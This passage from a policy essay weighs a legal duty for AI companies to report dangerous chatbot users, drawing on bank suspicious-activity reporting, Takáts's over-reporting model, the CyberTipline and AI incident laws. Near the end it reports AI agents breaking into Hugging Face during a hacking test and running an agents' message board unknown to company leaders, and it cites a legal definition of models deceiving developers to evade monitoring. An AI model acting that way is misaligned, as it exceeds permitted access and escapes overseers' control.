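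Few of the reports start an investigation. Of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened in 2025, 11.7% began with some kind of financial report, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious-activity report. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that this amounted to about 275 cases.

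Anthony's headline exaggerates the waste. Most of the 28.7 million reports are routine notices of cash transactions above $10,000, which don't imply suspicion. His figure of 275 covers only investigations that began with suspicious-activity reports, so it is fairer to compare it with the 4.8 million reports of that type. That is still about 17,500 reports for each investigation at this agency. Other agencies use the reports too, but FinCEN doesn't say how many investigations the FBI began because of one.

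The reports are more useful to investigators who already have a suspect. In 88.6% of the cases IRS investigators opened, the main subject had at least one financial report on file. The FBI arrested 5,957 people it could link to such reports, although the reports didn't necessarily lead to the arrests. Anthony cites William Fox, a former FinCEN director, who learned that the FBI valued the data for its verified names and addresses.

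In a money-laundering case, a record can be valuable even if it only helps the police years later. But someone has to act on a report about a planned shooting before the shooting happens, so a chatbot company would need a much faster system than the one banks use.

The people who receive the reports also have to sort them. The IRS says that teams in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to decide which reports deserve investigation. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the routine cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Banks get little feedback, and American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* describes GAO's complaint that FinCEN itself lacks information about how agencies use suspicious-activity reports.

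The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. NCMEC marked about 64,000 of them, fewer than one in 500, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies began to combine reports about the same widely shared material.

In 2024, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and other researchers at Stanford found that police struggled to tell which CyberTipline reports would lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked important details, and companies often didn't indicate whether an employee had looked at the file. This omission can delay police, because some US courts require them to get a warrant before opening a file that no one at the company has viewed. Careful human review before a company submits a report can therefore save police time.

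OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2025, when it was reportedly making only 15 to 30 police referrals a year over violence. The legal duty explains only part of the difference. Hash-matching software can recognise a known abuse image, but it can't show that a user means to carry out a shooting.

### How large fines can make reports useless

The economist Előd Takáts (2011) argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that the threat of punishment can produce too many reports. He used a mathematical model of banks and money laundering, which also appears in his 2006 working paper.

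In the model, the bank pays to check each transaction and then decides whether to report it. The government can fine the bank for failing to report a transaction that later proves to be money laundering, but never for reporting an honest customer. The government also can't see how strongly the bank suspected a transaction, only whether the bank reported it.

After checking a transaction, the bank reports it if:

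chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose that 1% of transactions involve laundering and that the bank's check gives the right answer 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 8.3% after a suspicious result and 0.11% after a clean one. A check costs $10, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers one in ten unreported cases. The bank's best choice depends on the fine:

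- **Below about $23,000**, the bank saves money by checking and reporting nothing.
- **Between about $23,000 and $892,000**, it reports only the suspicious results. These are 10.8% of all transactions, and 8.3% of them involve laundering.
- **Above $892,000**, it also reports the clean results. Only 1% of the reported transactions now involve laundering, the same share as before anyone checked.

At the highest fine, the reports cover every launderer but don't help the government find any of them. Their likelihood ratio, as defined earlier, has fallen from 9 to 1. In Takáts's model, the number of successful prosecutions therefore first rises with the fine, then falls back to where it started.

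The bank over-reports because a missed case harms the bank, while a false report mostly harms an innocent customer. The bank therefore leaves most of C_false out of the earlier cost-based threshold and reports at a much lower probability of harm than would be best for society.

The model implies, surprisingly, that fines for failing to report should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government will investigate those crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report them is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report.

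It also implies that reporting can be too cheap. If software cut the cost of a report in the example to $1 but a check still cost $10, no fine would produce useful reports. Checking would be worthwhile for the bank only if the fine exceeded $11,000, but the bank would report everything at any fine above about $9,000. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. An AI company could face the same problem if its software could send reports almost for free while careful human review remained expensive.

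### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN's fines for failures to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the transaction was suspicious.

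This pattern fits the model, but it covers only one country and a few years. For example, prosecutors may have brought fewer laundering cases after 2001 because they had moved staff to terrorism cases. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, which is hard to check because launderers hide what they do.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data to compare Italian banks' reports before and after official inspections. Banks reported more after an inspection, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is good evidence that pressure on banks doesn't always lower the quality of their reports.

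The other Italian study supports Takáts. In 2009, Italy began asking banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk and less on fixed criteria, partly to reduce useless reports. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) analysed the next few years and concluded that false reports had probably increased and missed cases had decreased. They couldn't count the missed cases, so they inferred the decrease from a model. They also mention that a backlog of reports built up at Italy's financial intelligence unit immediately after the change, and that the unit later reduced it considerably.

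These results can all be true. In Takáts's model, more pressure helps up to a point, and Italian inspections may have stayed below that point. The model also understates how much a report can convey, because a real suspicious-activity report includes a written account that an investigator can use to sort strong cases from weak ones. Over-reporting is therefore a real danger, but its extent depends on the size of the penalty and on what each report contains.

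US regulators seem to have accepted part of the criticism. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed to judge banks on how well their whole programme works, and acknowledged that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction (National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). That might reduce the pressure to report everything, but the proposal leaves the reporting requirements unchanged (Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program*).

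### Should AI companies have to report dangerous users?

Supporters of a legal duty say that a company shouldn't decide whether to report its own customer, because concern for its reputation or sales may influence the decision. A duty only partly solves this. U.S. Bank had a legal duty and still limited its alerts for years to save money. But the duty allowed prosecutors to obtain the bank's internal memos and punish it. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for a duty than removing commercial interests from the decision.

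Opponents worry about privacy because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend. As described earlier, Geist objects that a reporting duty would encourage companies to watch users more closely. Lawmakers could copy the child abuse law and require companies to report only what they already know. This would protect users' privacy better, but it would also reward companies for knowing less, since a company could avoid the duty by dismissing its reviewers.

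Requiring American companies to search every conversation could also make the evidence inadmissible, because a court might treat the companies as the government's agents and exclude what they found without a warrant. A workable compromise might require a report only after a trained reviewer has found a serious threat, and have a regulator check that the company employs enough reviewers. In the invented chatbot example, this rule would expose 27 users a week to a possible report instead of 1,009.

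A false report can do lasting harm. In 2022, the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin at a nurse's request, so that a doctor could see a swelling. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, which held years of emails and family photos. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported even Bob Dole, a former US presidential candidate, for money laundering.

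The bank rules offer little help to such people, who may never learn that a report exists. A reporting duty for AI companies could instead limit protection from lawsuits to companies that had a person read the conversation carefully, and could give users a way to correct the record. Under Canada's federal privacy law, an organisation that discloses someone's information without consent because of an emergency must inform that person in writing without delay. This is a useful precedent, though lawmakers might need to allow some delay where telling a dangerous user would put others at risk.

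Another objection is that troubled people will stop asking for help. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Griffin Edwards, who in 2014 compared homicide rates in US states before and after they adopted different versions of the Tarasoff rule. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn people increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients.

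This is one study of state-wide murder rates, and other changes in those states could have affected the result. Chatbot users also differ from patients, since many have no professional relationship to lose and the company may already report them under its own policy. Still, Edwards's finding is a good reason not to assume that a duty to report will save lives. A government that introduces such a duty should measure whether users in distress stop talking to chatbots about violence.

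The last objection, about police capacity, is a strong one given the CyberTipline's record. A national office could receive the AI companies' reports, combine those about the same person and pass only the serious ones on to local police. But it would need night staff and would add another handover. Companies could help the office by including the relevant conversation and stating how certain they were, which would also weaken the crying-wolf effect that Takáts describes.

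These arguments favour a narrow duty with moderate penalties over a broad one with enormous fines. They don't show that even a narrow duty would prevent more harm than it causes, because nobody has tested one on chatbot users.

Tumbler Ridge gave Canada more reason than most countries to consider requiring companies to report threats, but the federal government first pressed OpenAI for voluntary changes. Canadian law requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. For threats to life, federal privacy law permits disclosure but doesn't require it, much like US law. An earlier online harms bill, which died in January 2025, was mainly about social media and wouldn't have solved this problem. A new law would need to specify whether companies must report when there is an imminent threat, an identifiable victim or a reasonable suspicion, because that choice largely determines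 which users they report.

### Duties about the developer's own systems

A separate group of new laws requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their own systems. These laws raise fewer privacy problems because the reports are mostly about the company's software, not a customer. But they generally wouldn't require a company to warn the police about a user who might attack someone.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

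The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and nobody was physically injured. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the break-in met the definition, even though it affected another company.

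New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests specific deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, have separate deadlines under the Act.

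The distinction between users and systems isn't perfect. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system indirectly leads to, so a killing might qualify if a chatbot had advised the user who committed it. However, the company would report the killing only after it happened, too late to protect the victim.

An incident report also depends on somebody inside the company recognising the incident. OpenAI might never have reported the agents' message board to a regulator in May 2026, because the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about it. SB 53 addresses this in part by requiring large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must update the employee every month on its response, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This schedule is slow for an agent that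 is already on the internet, but sharing the reports makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody told them.
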